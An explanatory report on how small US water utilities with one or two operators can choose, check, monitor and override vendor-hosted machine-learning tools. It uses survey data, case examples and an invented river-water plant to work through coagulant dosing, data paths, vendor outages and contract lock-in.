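# How small water utilities oversee machine-learning tools supplied by vendors

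## What is a small water utility, and what does overseeing a machine-learning tool ask of it?

A water utility takes water from a well, a river, a lake or a neighbouring supplier, treats it where necessary and delivers it through pipes to homes and businesses. Most utilities in the United States are small. They serve a village, a small town or a mobile home park, and a handful of people run them. Vendors now offer these utilities machine-learning tools, which make predictions or recommendations using a model fitted to data rather than rules written by hand. Such a tool might forecast demand, flag a probable leak or recommend how much of a chemical to add. The vendor usually hosts and maintains the tool, so the utility pays a subscription and sees the results on a screen.

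The utility is still responsible for the water. Oversight requires someone there who can choose the tool on evidence, check its output, notice when it fails, and override or replace it. A big city can assign this work to engineers and data staff. In a town of 2,400 people, it falls to the one or two usually state-certified operators who run the treatment plant and the pipes, and they have to fit it into their working week.

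### How many there are

US law uses the term community water system for a system that supplies the same residents all year. The country has nearly 49,500 of them, serving more than 324 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, sorts systems into five classes by the number of people they serve. The Environmental Finance Center Network lists these as very small (up to 500), small (501 to 3,300), medium (up to 10,000), large (up to 100,000) and very large. Some official documents define small systems as those serving up to 3,300 people, and others include the medium class.

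If "small" means serving 3,300 people or fewer, 81% of community water systems are small, and together they serve 7% of customers. That is about 40,000 systems, averaging fewer than 600 customers each. With a threshold of 10,000 people, the Congressional Research Service's *Small Water Systems* counts more than 91% of systems as small, serving about 17% of customers. In this report, "small utility" means one that serves 10,000 people or fewer, unless a figure is given with the lower threshold.

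Small water utilities differ in who owns them and where they get their water. *Views of Small Community Water Systems on Partnerships and Partnership-Related Policies* (Milman, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the federal inventory of systems serving 10,000 or fewer people. Local governments own 46% of them, and private owners, including cooperatives and homeowners' associations, own 50%. About three-quarters pump groundwater, 18% buy water from another system, and only 6%, some 2,500 systems, draw on a river or lake. Well water tends to stay the same from week to week and often needs little treatment beyond disinfection, but river water changes with every storm, so operators have to keep making decisions about chemicals. A tool that recommends doses is therefore best suited to the few small utilities that draw on surface water, which also have the hardest treatment work.

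### Who runs them

EPA's *National Characteristics of Drinking Water Systems Serving 10,000 or Fewer People* (2011) has the best national staffing count, but its figures come from a 2006 survey. The page for EPA's *Community Water System Survey* lists no later edition. River and lake systems serving 501 to 3,300 people averaged 1.4 treatment plant operators, 1.1 operators for the pipe network, 0.5 managers and 0.8 administrators in full-time equivalents, or fewer than four full-time jobs in total. Groundwater systems of the same size averaged 0.6 treatment operators, while river and lake systems serving more than 10,000 people averaged 13.9. Across all systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, employees worked an average of 20 hours a week or less.

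More recent descriptions fit that picture, though they are not counts. In Governing's *New EPA Initiative Targets Struggling Rural Drinking Water Systems*, Charles Stephens of the National Rural Water Association, a trade group, said a small community's utility has "one to five employees". EPA's *Interagency Water Workforce Working Group Report to Congress* (2024) reports that small utilities often have a single operator who must be available every day, and that many rely on volunteers or share an operator with other systems. A shared operator may cover several utilities that are far apart and spend little time at any of them. One Arizona contractor interviewed by Circle of Blue, a news outlet that covers water, runs 11 systems, the smallest with 29 connections. Volunteers sit on the boards, most of which have never managed a capital project above $50,000. A credit analyst told Circle of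 Blue that staff at the smallest systems might also oversee the fire department, and that some small systems keep only paper records of their pipes.

Even a comparatively well-staffed utility can lack specialists who would help it oversee software. Eric Hill manages the utility in Russellville, Alabama, where 26 employees run both drinking water and sewage treatment. He told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the utility has no engineering department, compliance officer or lawyer (Hill, 2026, *Testimony of Eric Hill*). The same employees read meters during the day and repair mains that break overnight.

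Plenty of small utilities work well with few people. Milman and colleagues surveyed small systems from autumn 2023 and received 5,660 replies. About a third of respondents reported no operational challenges, and another third reported substantial or extreme ones. The true share in difficulty may be higher, because only 13% of small systems took part and the most overstretched operators are presumably the least likely to fill in a questionnaire.

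### Retirements, vacancies and turnover

Nearly every document about the water workforce contains an alarming number about retirement. These numbers range from 20% to more than 60%, and they measure different things.

The official projection is the least alarming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*, last updated in September 2025, projects that operator jobs will fall by 7% between 2024 and 2034, from 132,400 to 123,800, partly because automation will reduce the need for staff. It still projects about 10,700 openings a year, roughly 8% of the jobs, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, used an earlier round of these projections to check warnings about retirements. Its report, *Water and Wastewater Workforce*, said that 8.2% of operators would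 need replacing each year from 2016 to 2026, compared with 10.9% of workers in the economy as a whole. This suggests that operators leave at a fairly ordinary rate. Both sets of figures combine wastewater operators with drinking water operators, and large employers with small ones.

The most common claim is that a third of the workforce is near retirement. EPA used it in 2024, citing in part a Brookings Institution analysis that found about a third of operators were 55 or older in 2021. The figure began as an age count, but elsewhere in the same document EPA describes it as the share eligible to retire within ten years. In an August 2026 news release, EPA (2026) repeated "approximately one-third" without giving a source or a year.

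The evidence for "half" is weaker. Hill told Congress that up to half of the water and wastewater workforce would leave within ten years through retirement, attrition or career change, but cited no source. Taken literally, that isn't alarming, because steady turnover of 8% a year would turn over about half of the jobs in a decade. Water Online's *EPA Report Warns Of Critical 'Labor Shortage And Longterm Staffing Risks'* (2026), a June news item about New England, makes the much stronger claim that up to 50% will *retire* by 2035. It cites a recent EPA report without naming it, but EPA's own statements in 2024 and 2026 give the figure as a third. Stephens estimates that more than 60% of rural operators will be eligible to retire within ten years. However, Stephens is an official of an association that recruits and trains operators, and people who are eligible to retire often stay.

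The biggest recent survey, by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), the main professional body, mostly misses small utilities. It drew 2,171 responses in late 2025. AWWA's *Water utility leaders contend with forecasting for 'a moving target'* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents worked at utilities, mostly ones with at least 10,001 connections, or roughly 30,000 people at around three per connection. According to Water News Network's *We Need To Attract, Develop and Sustain Skilled Water Professionals*, the survey found that 21% of employees could retire within five years and that vacancies averaged 9%. Smart Cities Dive reports that the ageing workforce fell from third among respondents' concerns in 2023 to ninth in 2026.

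For small utilities, the evidence is mostly about hiring. In the survey by Milman and colleagues, 33% called hiring and keeping operators a substantial or extreme challenge, and 27% said the same of manpower generally. The small utilities among the 11 that GAO interviewed had trouble finding certified operators, so they trained beginners instead. The National League of Cities' *Building a Resilient Water Workforce in U.S. Cities* (2026) cites utility managers in Kentucky and West Virginia who report rising vacancies. The National Association of Water Companies (2026) lists an ageing workforce and competition from other industries among the common problems, based on interviews with 30 utilities and other parties in 18 states. None of these sources measures turnover at small utilities nationwide.

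Ordinary turnover is reason enough to worry about small utilities, even without the larger figures. Suppose a plant has two operators, each with the usual 8% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that at least one leaves is about 15% within a year and 57% within five. When one leaves, the plant loses half its operators, along with their knowledge of what Hill calls its "specific quirks", such as which valve to turn first or which pump runs hot. The plant could easily still be subscribed to a vendor's tool after the person who chose it has left.

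### From the sensor to the operator

The worked examples from here on use an invented plant. It treats river water for 2,400 people, has two operators and is unattended at night. It produces 50 cubic metres of water an hour and can store 200 cubic metres of treated water, or four hours' production. It subscribes to a vendor's tool that recommends chemical doses. All the figures are invented, though two operators is close to the average EPA found for a river plant of this size.

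River water carries fine particles of clay, algae and microbes that don't settle on their own, partly because most are negatively charged and repel one another. Coagulant, usually a salt of aluminium or iron, cancels the charge so that the particles clump together and then sink or catch in the filter. With too little coagulant, cloudy water gets through the filter and can carry germs that chlorine doesn't kill well. Too much costs money, produces extra sludge, and can turn the water acidic or leave the particles suspended again. The right dose changes with the river's cloudiness, temperature, acidity and load of dissolved plant matter.

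Four links connect the river to a decision about that dose:

1. A sensor measures something. At the intake, a turbidity meter shines light into the water and measures how much of it the particles scatter.
2. The reading goes as an electrical signal to a controller, a small industrial computer (engineers say PLC, for programmable logic controller). Many times a minute the controller reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. If the flow rises, it speeds up the coagulant pump.
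3. The controller exchanges data with the supervisory system, known as SCADA, which displays the readings, stores them and raises alarms.
4. The operator watches the SCADA screen and can send a new target back down to the controller.

If the screen fails, the controller keeps dosing because it runs its own program. A sensor fault is worse, because a meter with a dirty lens sends the same wrong number to the controller, the screen and any tool that takes its data from them. Only the operator can check the reading, by taking a water sample at the intake and testing it.

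Small utilities vary in how much of this chain they own. Russellville used a proprietary telemetry system to relay readings from distant sites for more than 25 years. It replaced that system with modern SCADA only in 2024. A contractor known as an integrator typically installs and connects such equipment, often for many utilities in one region.

At night the operator goes home and the plant runs with no one there. Regulators have considered this for some time. The Great Lakes - Upper Mississippi River Board (2012), whose design standards come from ten states and Ontario, devotes a policy statement to unattended plants that treat surface water. The *Wisconsin Administrative Code* lists what unattended operation involves, including an alarm when chemical feed leaves its desired range, a designated standby operator, a daily visit and manual override of every function in the plant.

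### Three ways to set one dose

Suppose an engineer programmed the invented plant's controller with a fixed rule to add 20 milligrams of coagulant per litre, plus half a milligram for every unit of turbidity above 10. At a turbidity of 30, the dose is 30 milligrams per litre. A milligram per litre is the same as a gram per cubic metre, so at 50 cubic metres an hour the pump has to deliver 1,500 grams an hour. (These numbers are invented too.) Anyone can check the calculation by hand. The rule is crude because it uses only turbidity and leaves out temperature and everything else, so the operators correct the dose from experience.

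An advisory tool recommends an action that a person must carry out. The vendor fits a model to past records of river conditions, doses and results. This morning the river is cold, and the model's output is 36 milligrams per litre, while the rule gives 30. The pump's feed rises to 1,800 grams an hour only when an operator enters the new figure. An operator who doubts the figure can run a jar test by filling a row of beakers with river water, stirring a different dose into each, letting them settle and seeing which comes out clearest.

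A closed-loop tool changes the setting itself, without a person's approval each time. It writes 36 to the controller and the pump speeds up. If 30 was the right setting, the plant overdoses the water until an alarm or a person stops it. In ten unattended hours, the plant would overdose 500 cubic metres, two and a half times what its tank holds.

The advisory tool is probably the safe choice for a small plant during the day, but the invented plant has nobody there at night to act on its advice. If a storm muddies the river at two in the morning, the tool can recommend a higher dose, but the pump will hold the dose that an operator approved at five the previous afternoon. The fixed rule, had the operators left it running, would at least have raised the dose as turbidity rose. The plants with the fewest staff therefore have the most to gain from letting the tool set the dose itself, but they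 are also the least able to catch its mistakes.

In practice, the line between the two can blur. If an operator accepts every recommendation without reading it, the tool is in effect closed-loop. And an integrator can program the controller to reject any dose outside set limits, which makes a closed-loop tool much less worrying.

### What the four tasks take

Utilities rarely choose a tool based on evidence, and doing so requires the skills a small utility is least likely to have. The buyer needs results from plants with similar water, including during bad weeks, and ideally a trial in which the tool runs for a season alongside the operators' own decisions without affecting the pump. To judge the trial, the utility needs its own computer-readable records of river readings, doses and filtered water. Somebody then has to ask which conditions the model's training data covered and how far off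 its worst recommendations were. This takes weeks of part-time work at a plant that may have only half of a manager's time. Larger utilities haven't necessarily done this work either. Smart Cities Dive reports that nearly half of utilities in the AWWA survey had no established priorities governing their use of AI.

Checking a tool's output is much closer to what operators already do. Their ordinary duties and skills, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, include testing samples and applying formulas to work out treatment. To check a coagulant dose, an operator needs a reliable turbidity reading, the filter's recent performance and sometimes a jar test, which takes most of an hour. The operator does not need to know anything about machine learning. The difficulty is finding the time, particularly for a contract operator with other plants to visit the same day.

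Noticing failure is harder, because a tool can fail without any single recommendation looking absurd. The important kind of failure is drift, a loss of accuracy when conditions move away from those in the model's training data, as they might after a wildfire upstream or a change of coagulant brand. Each day's dose seems plausible, and the error shows only over many days. To see it, somebody has to log what the tool recommended, what the operator did and how the water turned out, then review the log every week or so. This takes little more skill than plotting two lines and asking why they are separating, but few people will keep it up for months while the tool appears to be working.

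Checking and noticing take about as much time at a small plant as at a large one. Suppose the invented plant runs one 45-minute jar test a day and spends an hour a week on the log. That comes to a little over six hours a week, or about 8% of the 80 hours its two operators work between them. River or lake systems serving more than 10,000 people average 13.9 treatment operators, according to EPA, and the same six hours is about 1% of their combined time. A careful plant would do some of those jar tests anyway, and a big utility may have several plants and several tools to watch, so the real gap is narrower than the seven to one these figures imply. Even so, much of the work of oversight depends on the number of tools, not the number of customers, which puts small utilities at a disadvantage whether or not the tool is any good. Small utilities already break drinking water rules more often than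 large ones, and they already rely on publicly funded visiting specialists for help.

Overriding the tool can take seconds if the integrator left a manual setting on the controller and the operator knows what dose to enter. The operator's knowledge is easier to lose than the manual setting, because it takes practice to keep. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that operators must be able to run equipment by hand when a power outage or an electrical fault causes the plant to malfunction. But an operator who joined after the tool arrived may never have set the dose for muddy river water without it. Replacing the tool takes weeks or months, and depends on whether the utility decided at the start to keep its own copy of the data and whether anyone wrote down the old dosing rule.

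## Which machine-learning tools do small utilities use, and how do they get them?

Most documented uses of machine learning at small utilities are outside the treatment plant. Staff feed handwritten logs to chatbots, surveyors look for leaks by satellite, and analysts predict which homes have lead pipes. The published results for tools that recommend chemical doses, like the one at the invented plant, come from larger plants such as Akron's in Ohio.

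Vendors label very different products as AI, so it helps to sort them by what they do and what happens when they are wrong.

| What the tool does | A typical error | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Answers staff questions, drafts reports | Misreads a log entry | A wrong report, or a wrong action if the question was about treatment |
| Ranks pipes for replacement | Puts a sound pipe first | Wasted money, and a burst somewhere else |
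| Predicts lead service lines | Labels a lead pipe as copper | A household goes on drinking through lead |
| Finds leaks | Flags dry ground, or misses a leak | A wasted day, or more lost water |
| Flags odd sensor readings | Passes a faulty reading | The plant acts on a false number |
| Recommends doses | Recommends too little coagulant | Cloudy water, if an operator accepts it |
| Changes settings | Applies too little coagulant | Cloudy water, with no one having approved the dose |

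The potential harm rises roughly from top to bottom, but even a chatbot can cause harm if it gives an operator a wrong answer about chlorine. The harm also depends on how soon someone notices the error. A crew sent to dig where there is no leak finds out the same day, but a pipe wrongly labelled as copper may go unnoticed because nobody has much reason to dig it up.

### Chatbots and paperwork

The town of Victoria, Virginia, is using generative AI (models that produce text or images) to turn handwritten water quality logs into spreadsheets. The example comes from *How GenAI is Supercharging Digital Transformation for Rural Water Utilities* (2025), a blog post by Qatium, which sells software for managing water networks. The spreadsheets speed up compliance reporting and allow basic trend analysis. The post gives no error rate, which matters because a chlorine reading of 0.1 copied as 1.0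 would hide a disinfection problem. An operator could check a sample of rows against the handwritten logs in a few minutes.

The same post describes a chatbot in Carlton, Georgia, that answers questions about chlorine. According to *How AI Can Solve The "Silver Tsunami" And Support Small Water Utilities* (Bonawandt, 2025), the Water Research Foundation, which funds research for the industry, built the chatbot. The developers used regulations, water quality data and hours of interviews with Jerry Kemp, an 82-year-old operator whom utilities across rural Georgia used to call for advice. The answers include a tip in Kemp's own words. Neither account reports how often the answers are right. An experienced operator would probably notice bad advice about chlorine, but new operators, who need the chatbot most, might not.

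These pilots are part of a wider effort. The Water Research Foundation's *The Role of Generative AI (GenAI) for the Global Water Sector* describes a $68,500 project to try existing chatbots on everyday utility work, and Qatium reports that more than 20 US utilities took part. In a later call for proposals, the Water Research Foundation (2026) offers up to $200,000 to repeat at least four pilots at two more utilities each. The money would also pay for a catalogue of the AI agents (tools that carry out tasks in several steps) already in use in the sector. Evidently, it is still unclear whether a pilot that works in one town will work in another.

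### Leaks

Satellite radar can detect soil made wet by water leaking from a buried main. According to StateScoop's *New Mexico is using satellites and AI to help rural water systems*, the state's LeakTracer programme applies machine learning to radar data to find possible leaks. Crews then walk the pipeline with sensitive microphones and listen for running water.

The New Mexico Environment Department (2026) pays for satellite leak-detection surveys at rural systems serving fewer than 20,000 people, and the utilities pay only for repairs. A pilot in five communities found more than 78 verified leaks and saved an estimated 345,000 gallons a day in the first half of 2025. *New Mexico Expands State Funded Satellite Leak Detection Program Following Breakthrough Success*, a press release from the vendor, ASTERRA, lists the five communities, which include the mountain village of Cloudcroft. The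 state has since given ASTERRA a four-year contract.

Crews confirmed the leaks on the ground, but the count doesn't show how good the model is. Judging that would require knowing how many flagged spots had no leak, and how many leaks the same crews would have found by walking the mains without the satellite. Some New Mexico systems lose 40% to 70% of their treated water, so a crew with good microphones might find leaks almost anywhere it listened.

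A vendor's account from Idaho raises the same doubt. Oldcastle Infrastructure (2025) claims that its technology found 22 hidden leaks on 62 miles of pipe in Hailey, a city of about 9,900. Together, the leaks were losing 59 million gallons a year, or about 16 gallons a day for every resident. The city had already estimated that 29% of its water never reached customers.

### Lead service lines

A service line is the pipe that connects a building to the water main. Federal rules required US utilities to list the materials of their service lines by October 2024, but many had poor records. Greiling and Robinson, in *Lead-Free Water Challenge*, mention an inspector who consistently wrote "lead" to mean the service line, whatever its material. They say that sometimes as many as half of the records they test are wrong. Both work for BlueConduit, which sells predictions of pipe material to fill gaps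 in the records. EPA (2025) describes the general method, in which a model predicts the material from patterns in data such as home age, tax records and earlier tests, but endorses no particular technique.

Two Chicago suburbs, Flossmoor and Hazel Crest, tried this in 2020 and 2021. *Developing Lead Service Line Inventories Using Predictive Analytics* (2021), the project's handbook by IBM Service Corps, Center for Neighborhood Technology and BlueConduit, describes the Hazel Crest model. The village had mailed a survey to every home in 2017, with pictures of lead and copper pipes, and about 10% of households replied. Of these, 286 reported lead and 153 copper. The team added homes from the village's list of high-risk sampling sites and assumed that anything built after 1991 had no lead. It then fitted a multiple linear regression relating pipe material to characteristics such as the age and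 value of the property, and used it to estimate the chance of lead at every other home. This is machine learning only in the broad sense of a model fitted to data.

The survey is the weak point. If, among similar houses, owners who had found lead were more likely to reply, the model will overstate the risk across the village. Greiling and Robinson make the general point that predictions are only as good as the sample of homes behind them. The handbook's fallback for communities with too little data is to start with the oldest homes, and a model is worth the trouble only if it does better than that simple ranking.

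Hazel Crest has roughly 4,500 homes, so it probably serves slightly more than 10,000 people, the limit for a small utility. It still needed a nonprofit, advice from a vendor and a team of volunteers from IBM.

### Pipes, sensors and doses

The evidence for the other tools comes mostly from bigger utilities, and some of the evidence on pipe-ranking tools is about what utilities intend to do. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (Rapp, Capener and Sowby, 2023) surveyed utilities serving at least 100,000 people. One respondent said that it was short of employees and might use AI to judge the condition of its pipes. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), based on a survey of 100 professionals, calls AI adoption "almost nonexistent". A village with paper records of its mains would have trouble supplying the break history that a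 pipe-ranking model needs.

Pham, a consultant at the Government Finance Officers Association, notes that many small utilities lack the sensors, SCADA or digital meters needed for models that flag a sudden drop in pressure or a rise in flow. The Hampton Roads Sanitation District, a large wastewater utility in Virginia, has an assistant that helps staff troubleshoot faulty sensors. Qatium says the assistant draws on live readings, manufacturers' specifications and years of technical emails, but few small utilities have a comparable archive.

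For dosing, the closest small-town example is Campbell, Ohio. The undergraduate thesis *Barriers to Technology Adoption in the Water Treatment Industry* (Adams, 2022) retells the case from material published by the vendor, Fontus Blue. The plant had raised its chlorine dose to deal with toxins from algae, and the extra chlorine was producing harmful by-products. Fontus Blue supplied cloud software in which operators enter water quality figures and simulate different treatments. By-products then fell to the lowest level in the plant's history. The thesis doesn't describe this software as machine learning, and a simulator can work from chemical equations alone.

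The utilities that use Fontus Blue's machine-learning tools are larger. The company says Akron cut its chemical costs by 25%, or $1.2 million, in 2020, and Mentor, Ohio, cut its chemical costs by 23% in 2021. These figures cover whole plants over whole years, so cleaner source water or cheaper chemicals could account for part of the savings.

Even if Akron's reported saving is accurate, a smaller plant would save less. Akron treats about 30 million gallons a day. The invented plant treats 1,200 cubic metres, or about 317,000 gallons, so at Akron's saving per gallon it would save around $12,700 a year. Checking the tool with a daily jar test and a weekly look at the log takes about 325 hours a year. The saving is therefore about $39 per hour of checking, before subscription fees. A small plant would need some other reason to buy the tool, such as steadier water quality or help for a new operator.

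Closed-loop tools are even rarer. None of the large utilities that answered Rapp and colleagues had a fully integrated AI application, and one respondent wrote that a water system should never be "set on automatic".

### How a tool arrives

Some utilities approach vendors themselves. Campbell went to Fontus Blue first about algae and later about by-products, and the vendor calibrated the models and trained the operators. Buying or subscribing directly at least gives a utility the chance to ask for evidence, but the person who will use the tool may not be involved. All 27 people who answered Adams's question about technology decisions said management was involved, and fewer than half said operators were.

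A tool can also come as a feature of something the utility already owns. BlueConduit's *Proactive Lead Service Line (LSL) Management* offers its predictions inside mapping software from Esri. In other cases the machine learning may be part of a piece of equipment, and the buyer may not know it is there, in which case they can't watch the model for drift. Rapp and colleagues suspected that some utilities that said they didn't use AI actually did.

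Consultants and aid programmes bring the expertise, produce a map or a list, and leave. Hazel Crest got its lead predictions this way, and a nonprofit's Lead-Free Water Challenge brought BlueConduit to six municipalities. The map or list starts to go out of date as soon as crews replace the first pipes, so the handbook from the Chicago suburbs recommends that communities decide early who will maintain the data. In New Mexico the state is the customer, so each village doesn't have to judge the vendor itself.

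A contract operator could also bring in a tool. The Arizona contractor who runs 11 systems, for example, might buy one subscription and use it at all of them. The boards of those systems would then depend on a tool they did not choose and might not hear about unless they asked.

Operators need less permission to use chatbots than to use other machine-learning tools. Microsoft Copilot costs $30 a month per person, according to Bonawandt, or $720 a year for the invented plant's two operators. A board could easily overlook that amount, and an operator with a personal account doesn't have to ask for money. Bonawandt recommends an enterprise version with data sharing turned off, but someone at the utility has to know the setting exists.

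### What the surveys found

The best survey of AI adoption deliberately excluded small utilities. Rapp and colleagues listed 493 US systems serving 100,000 people or more, because these seemed most likely to use AI, and invited 366 of them. Forty-nine (13%) replied. Twelve of those (24%) had used AI in some form, all in experiments, manual analyses or partial integrations. With sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 36%. The low response rate adds more doubt, since some of the people contacted said they didn't know how to answer.

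The most common barriers were uncertainty about payback and a lack of AI expertise. One respondent thought that software and programmers cost more than trained water professionals. Only two of the 12 users reported saving money, and only one reported saving time or labour.

The journal received the paper in May 2022, so the answers predate ChatGPT. Rapp and colleagues guess that small utilities use AI much less than large ones because their systems are simpler. That seems right for dosing and pipe models but could easily be wrong for chatbots, which don't need sensors or a complicated network.

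Adams's spring 2022 survey did include smaller plants, but it had only 28 respondents, mostly in Ohio, and many were already Fontus Blue customers. They rated barriers to new technology in general from 1 to 10, putting cybersecurity first at 8.25, followed by prior investment (7.07), funding (6.86) and staff expertise (6.75). Fear of losing jobs came last, at 3.54. Of the 26 people who answered the question about AI, seven (27%) named funding as the single greatest obstacle and six (23%) named cybersecurity.

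All six respondents who gave funding a 10 ran plants with a capacity below 5 million gallons a day, while Akron's two respondents averaged 5.5. A plant below that capacity can still be 15 times the size of the invented one, so this is only weak evidence about small utilities. Adams also found that staff expertise was among the least important obstacles to AI, whereas the large utilities ranked it near the top. Perhaps people who can already call a vendor worry less about what their own staff know.

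Pham refers small systems to aiWATERS, a 2023 framework from Virginia Tech for adopting AI. The research behind it compared utilities by size, but only 11 replied, and most of them were large. It counted utilities serving fewer than 50,000 people as small. The small ones used no AI and hoped to explore it within five to ten years. They could pay consultants to set up a tool, but worried about keeping it working after the consultants left.

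*Overcoming Barriers to Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, a trade article by Force, is hard to reconcile with this. It cites the market research firm Bluefield as finding that large and small utilities are the most digitally advanced, with medium ones behind. The article doesn't say how Bluefield defined the sizes or measured how advanced the utilities were, and a utility can have modern meters and billing without using any machine learning.

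The newest large survey, which AWWA ran in late 2025, mostly missed small utilities. AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) reports that 49% have no policy governing AI use, while 56% expect some benefit from generative AI. The survey was voluntary and anonymous, according to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*. The lack of a policy is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that nobody at the utility uses AI, or that everybody does and management hasn't written a policy yet.

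The full AWWA report groups respondents by number of connections, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams, but AWWA's public summary doesn't split the AI answers that way. So the published figures from these surveys don't include a rate of AI use for utilities serving 10,000 people or fewer.

### A purchase that came too early

The Central Valley Water Reclamation Facility, a wastewater plant in Utah, bought advanced analytics software before the plant was ready to use it. Two of its engineers describe the purchase in *Building AI Readiness In Wastewater Utilities* (Prasad and Mansell, 2026), but they don't name the product or give its price. The software exposed gaps in the plant's data, hardware and connections between systems, and those gaps limited the software's usefulness.

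The plant then set up central records that show who altered which figure, upgraded its sensors and SCADA, and had staff review laboratory results in several stages before anyone relied on them. Whenever it replaced major electrical equipment, it chose models that report their own data. The main AI project that Prasad and Mansell describe, now close to deployment, is a system that switches off less important equipment when the power supply sags. It follows priorities that people set in advance, so this part of it is closer to a fixed rule than to machine learning.

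Central Valley had a chief engineer and a controls engineer to work out what had gone wrong, and major capital projects that gave it a chance to fix the problem. A small utility that made the same mistake might keep paying for software that nobody opens. With a dosing tool, it might not even notice the mistake. Suppose the invented plant had only a paper log, with the river's turbidity recorded at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. each day. The vendor would have 730 readings from a year, and a storm that peaked at 2 a.m. would barely appear in them. The vendor could still fit a model to the log, and the model would probably do well on most days because the river is usually calm.

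## What does a small utility depend on its vendor for?

Suppose the invented plant has replaced its paper log with sensors that report every five minutes, and the vendor has enough records to fit a decent model. On the cold morning described earlier, the river's turbidity is 30 and the tool recommends 36 milligrams of coagulant per litre. The operator sees one number on a web page, but that number depends on a data link, the vendor's servers and a model that only the vendor's staff can alter. A fault in any of these could change the number or stop it from appearing.

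### The path of one recommendation

Set-ups vary. The table shows a plausible one for the invented plant.

| Step | Who holds the data | Who can change the result | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller converts the meter's signal into a turbidity of 30 | The utility | Operators, by recalibrating the meter; the integrator, by changing the conversion | The reading on the SCADA screen |
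| A gateway (a small computer that passes data between networks) copies the reading and sends it out by cellular modem | The utility, until the reading leaves the plant | Whoever set up the gateway, usually the vendor or the integrator | Perhaps a light showing that the link works |
| The vendor's servers store the reading and fill any gaps | The vendor, often on computers it rents from a cloud company | The vendor | Usually nothing |
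| The model turns the readings into a dose of 36.4 | The vendor | The vendor, by retraining or replacing the model | Nothing yet |
| A few fixed rules round the dose, cap it and decide whether to display it | The vendor | The vendor, and operators if there is a settings page | The settings, if the vendor shows them |
| A web page displays 36 | The vendor | The vendor | The number, perhaps with a chart |
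| An operator types 36 into SCADA | The utility | The operator | The old dose and the new one |

The operator can't see the middle of this path, where routine data handling can matter as much as the model. Suppose the modem loses its signal at 5 a.m., and a storm then raises the turbidity from 30 to 80. If the vendor's software fills the gap with the last reading it received, the tool will keep recommending 36 milligrams, while the old fixed rule would call for 55. The SCADA screen will still show 80, because its reading never leaves the plant. An operator who compares the two screens will catch the problem if the web page shows which reading the advice is based on.

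The display rules are just as easy to overlook. Suppose the pump is set to 32 milligrams, the model recommends 36, and the tool shows a new dose only when it differs from the current one by at least 3. The operator sees 36. If the vendor then raises that threshold to 5 for all its customers because some complained about constant small changes, the model still produces 36, but the operator's page shows that no change is needed.

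An advisory tool only needs the plant to send readings out, since its advice appears on a web page with no connection to the controller. A closed-loop tool needs a connection into the plant, and so does a technician repairing the plant's equipment remotely. These inbound connections are useful to the utility, but someone else could misuse them.

### When the vendor's servers stop

A hosted tool stops working when its servers do, even if the plant is running normally. In a recent example, utilities lost billing and payment services supplied by Continental Utility Solutions Inc. (CUSI), an Arkansas company. The services began to fail for water suppliers in several states on 10 October 2026, as Topping (2026) reported in *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments*. Customers of Culleoka Water Supply Corporation in Texas could neither pay online nor see their accounts. Account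 payments returned two days later, but guest and telephone payments were not back until the middle of the week. Kempner, another Texas supplier, announced a full recovery the following Thursday.

The utilities could do little except wait and pass on what they heard. Penrose Water District in Colorado relayed CUSI's statement that payments already submitted were going through as expected. Pleasant Valley Mutual Water Company in California couldn't say when service would return. Kempner blamed a security incident at its payment processor without naming the company. CUSI has not explained the cause, so it is unclear whether the outage was an attack. Ransomware at BridgePay, a Florida payments company, was the confirmed cause of a similar failure in February that disrupted utility billing in Palm Bay, Florida, and Frisco, Texas.

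None of this affected the water, and customers could still leave a cheque in a drop box. If a dosing tool fails, operators can similarly fall back on a jar test or the old fixed rule. Losing the tool for five calm days would cause the invented plant's operators little trouble, but losing it for five days of storms would be much worse with a new operator on duty who had never set a dose alone.

### Retraining and sensors

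Even a tool that never goes offline needs maintenance, and only the vendor can do some of it. Suppose the vendor retrains the invented plant's model every January. In March the plant switches to a coagulant that is 20% stronger, so the right dose on a day like the one above is 30 milligrams, but the model still recommends 36. The plant then uses an extra 7.2 kilograms a day, or more than two tonnes by the following January if every day were similar and nobody noticed. An operator who knows the new product's strength can divide the recommendation by 1.2. After a wildfire, ash and dissolved plant matter change how the river water responds to coagulant, and no such simple correction exists, so the plant has to wait for the vendor or stop using the tool in the meantime.

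Retraining can also make the tool worse at one plant with unusual water, even if the new version does better on average across the vendor's customers. And the vendor depends on operators for good training data. If operators always accept the tool's dose, the records contain only the tool's choices and their results, and no one can tell from them whether 30 milligrams would have worked as well as 36. Jar tests supply that comparison, so a plant that gives them up to save time loses its check on the tool and deprives the vendor of its best means of improving the model.

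A vendor's tool may also make the utility depend on new sensors. A dosing model, for example, may need to know how much ultraviolet light the river water absorbs, which indicates the load of dissolved plant matter. Each new sensor needs cleaning, calibration and eventually spare parts. If three extra sensors each take half an hour a week, the operators of the invented plant spend another 78 hours a year on them. The vendor could take over the work, but if its technician visits only every three months, a lens that fouls in two weeks will stay dirty for most of the time between visits.

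### The cost of leaving

When a utility cancels its contract with a vendor, what it can take away depends largely on how the vendor stored the utility's data. Eight sensors reporting every five minutes produce about 841,000 readings a year, which would fit on a memory stick as a plain file. If the vendor offers only charts or monthly averages, another company can't train a model on them. Even a complete file may be useless if the columns have names like "AI_07" and nobody at the plant knows which one was the intake turbidity meter. The vendor normally keeps the fitted model in any case, so a replacement tool starts with no record at the plant and needs a new trial.

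A vendor can charge more when its customer would find it hard to leave. Say the invented plant pays $6,000 a year, and the price rises by 15% at each renewal. After six rises it pays about $13,900, more than the roughly $12,700 a year that it would save on chemicals at Akron's reported rate. The board might still pay, because switching would take a season of work that its two operators don't have time for. A town of 2,400 also has little bargaining power, whereas a large city facing the same increase could threaten to take a valuable account elsewhere.

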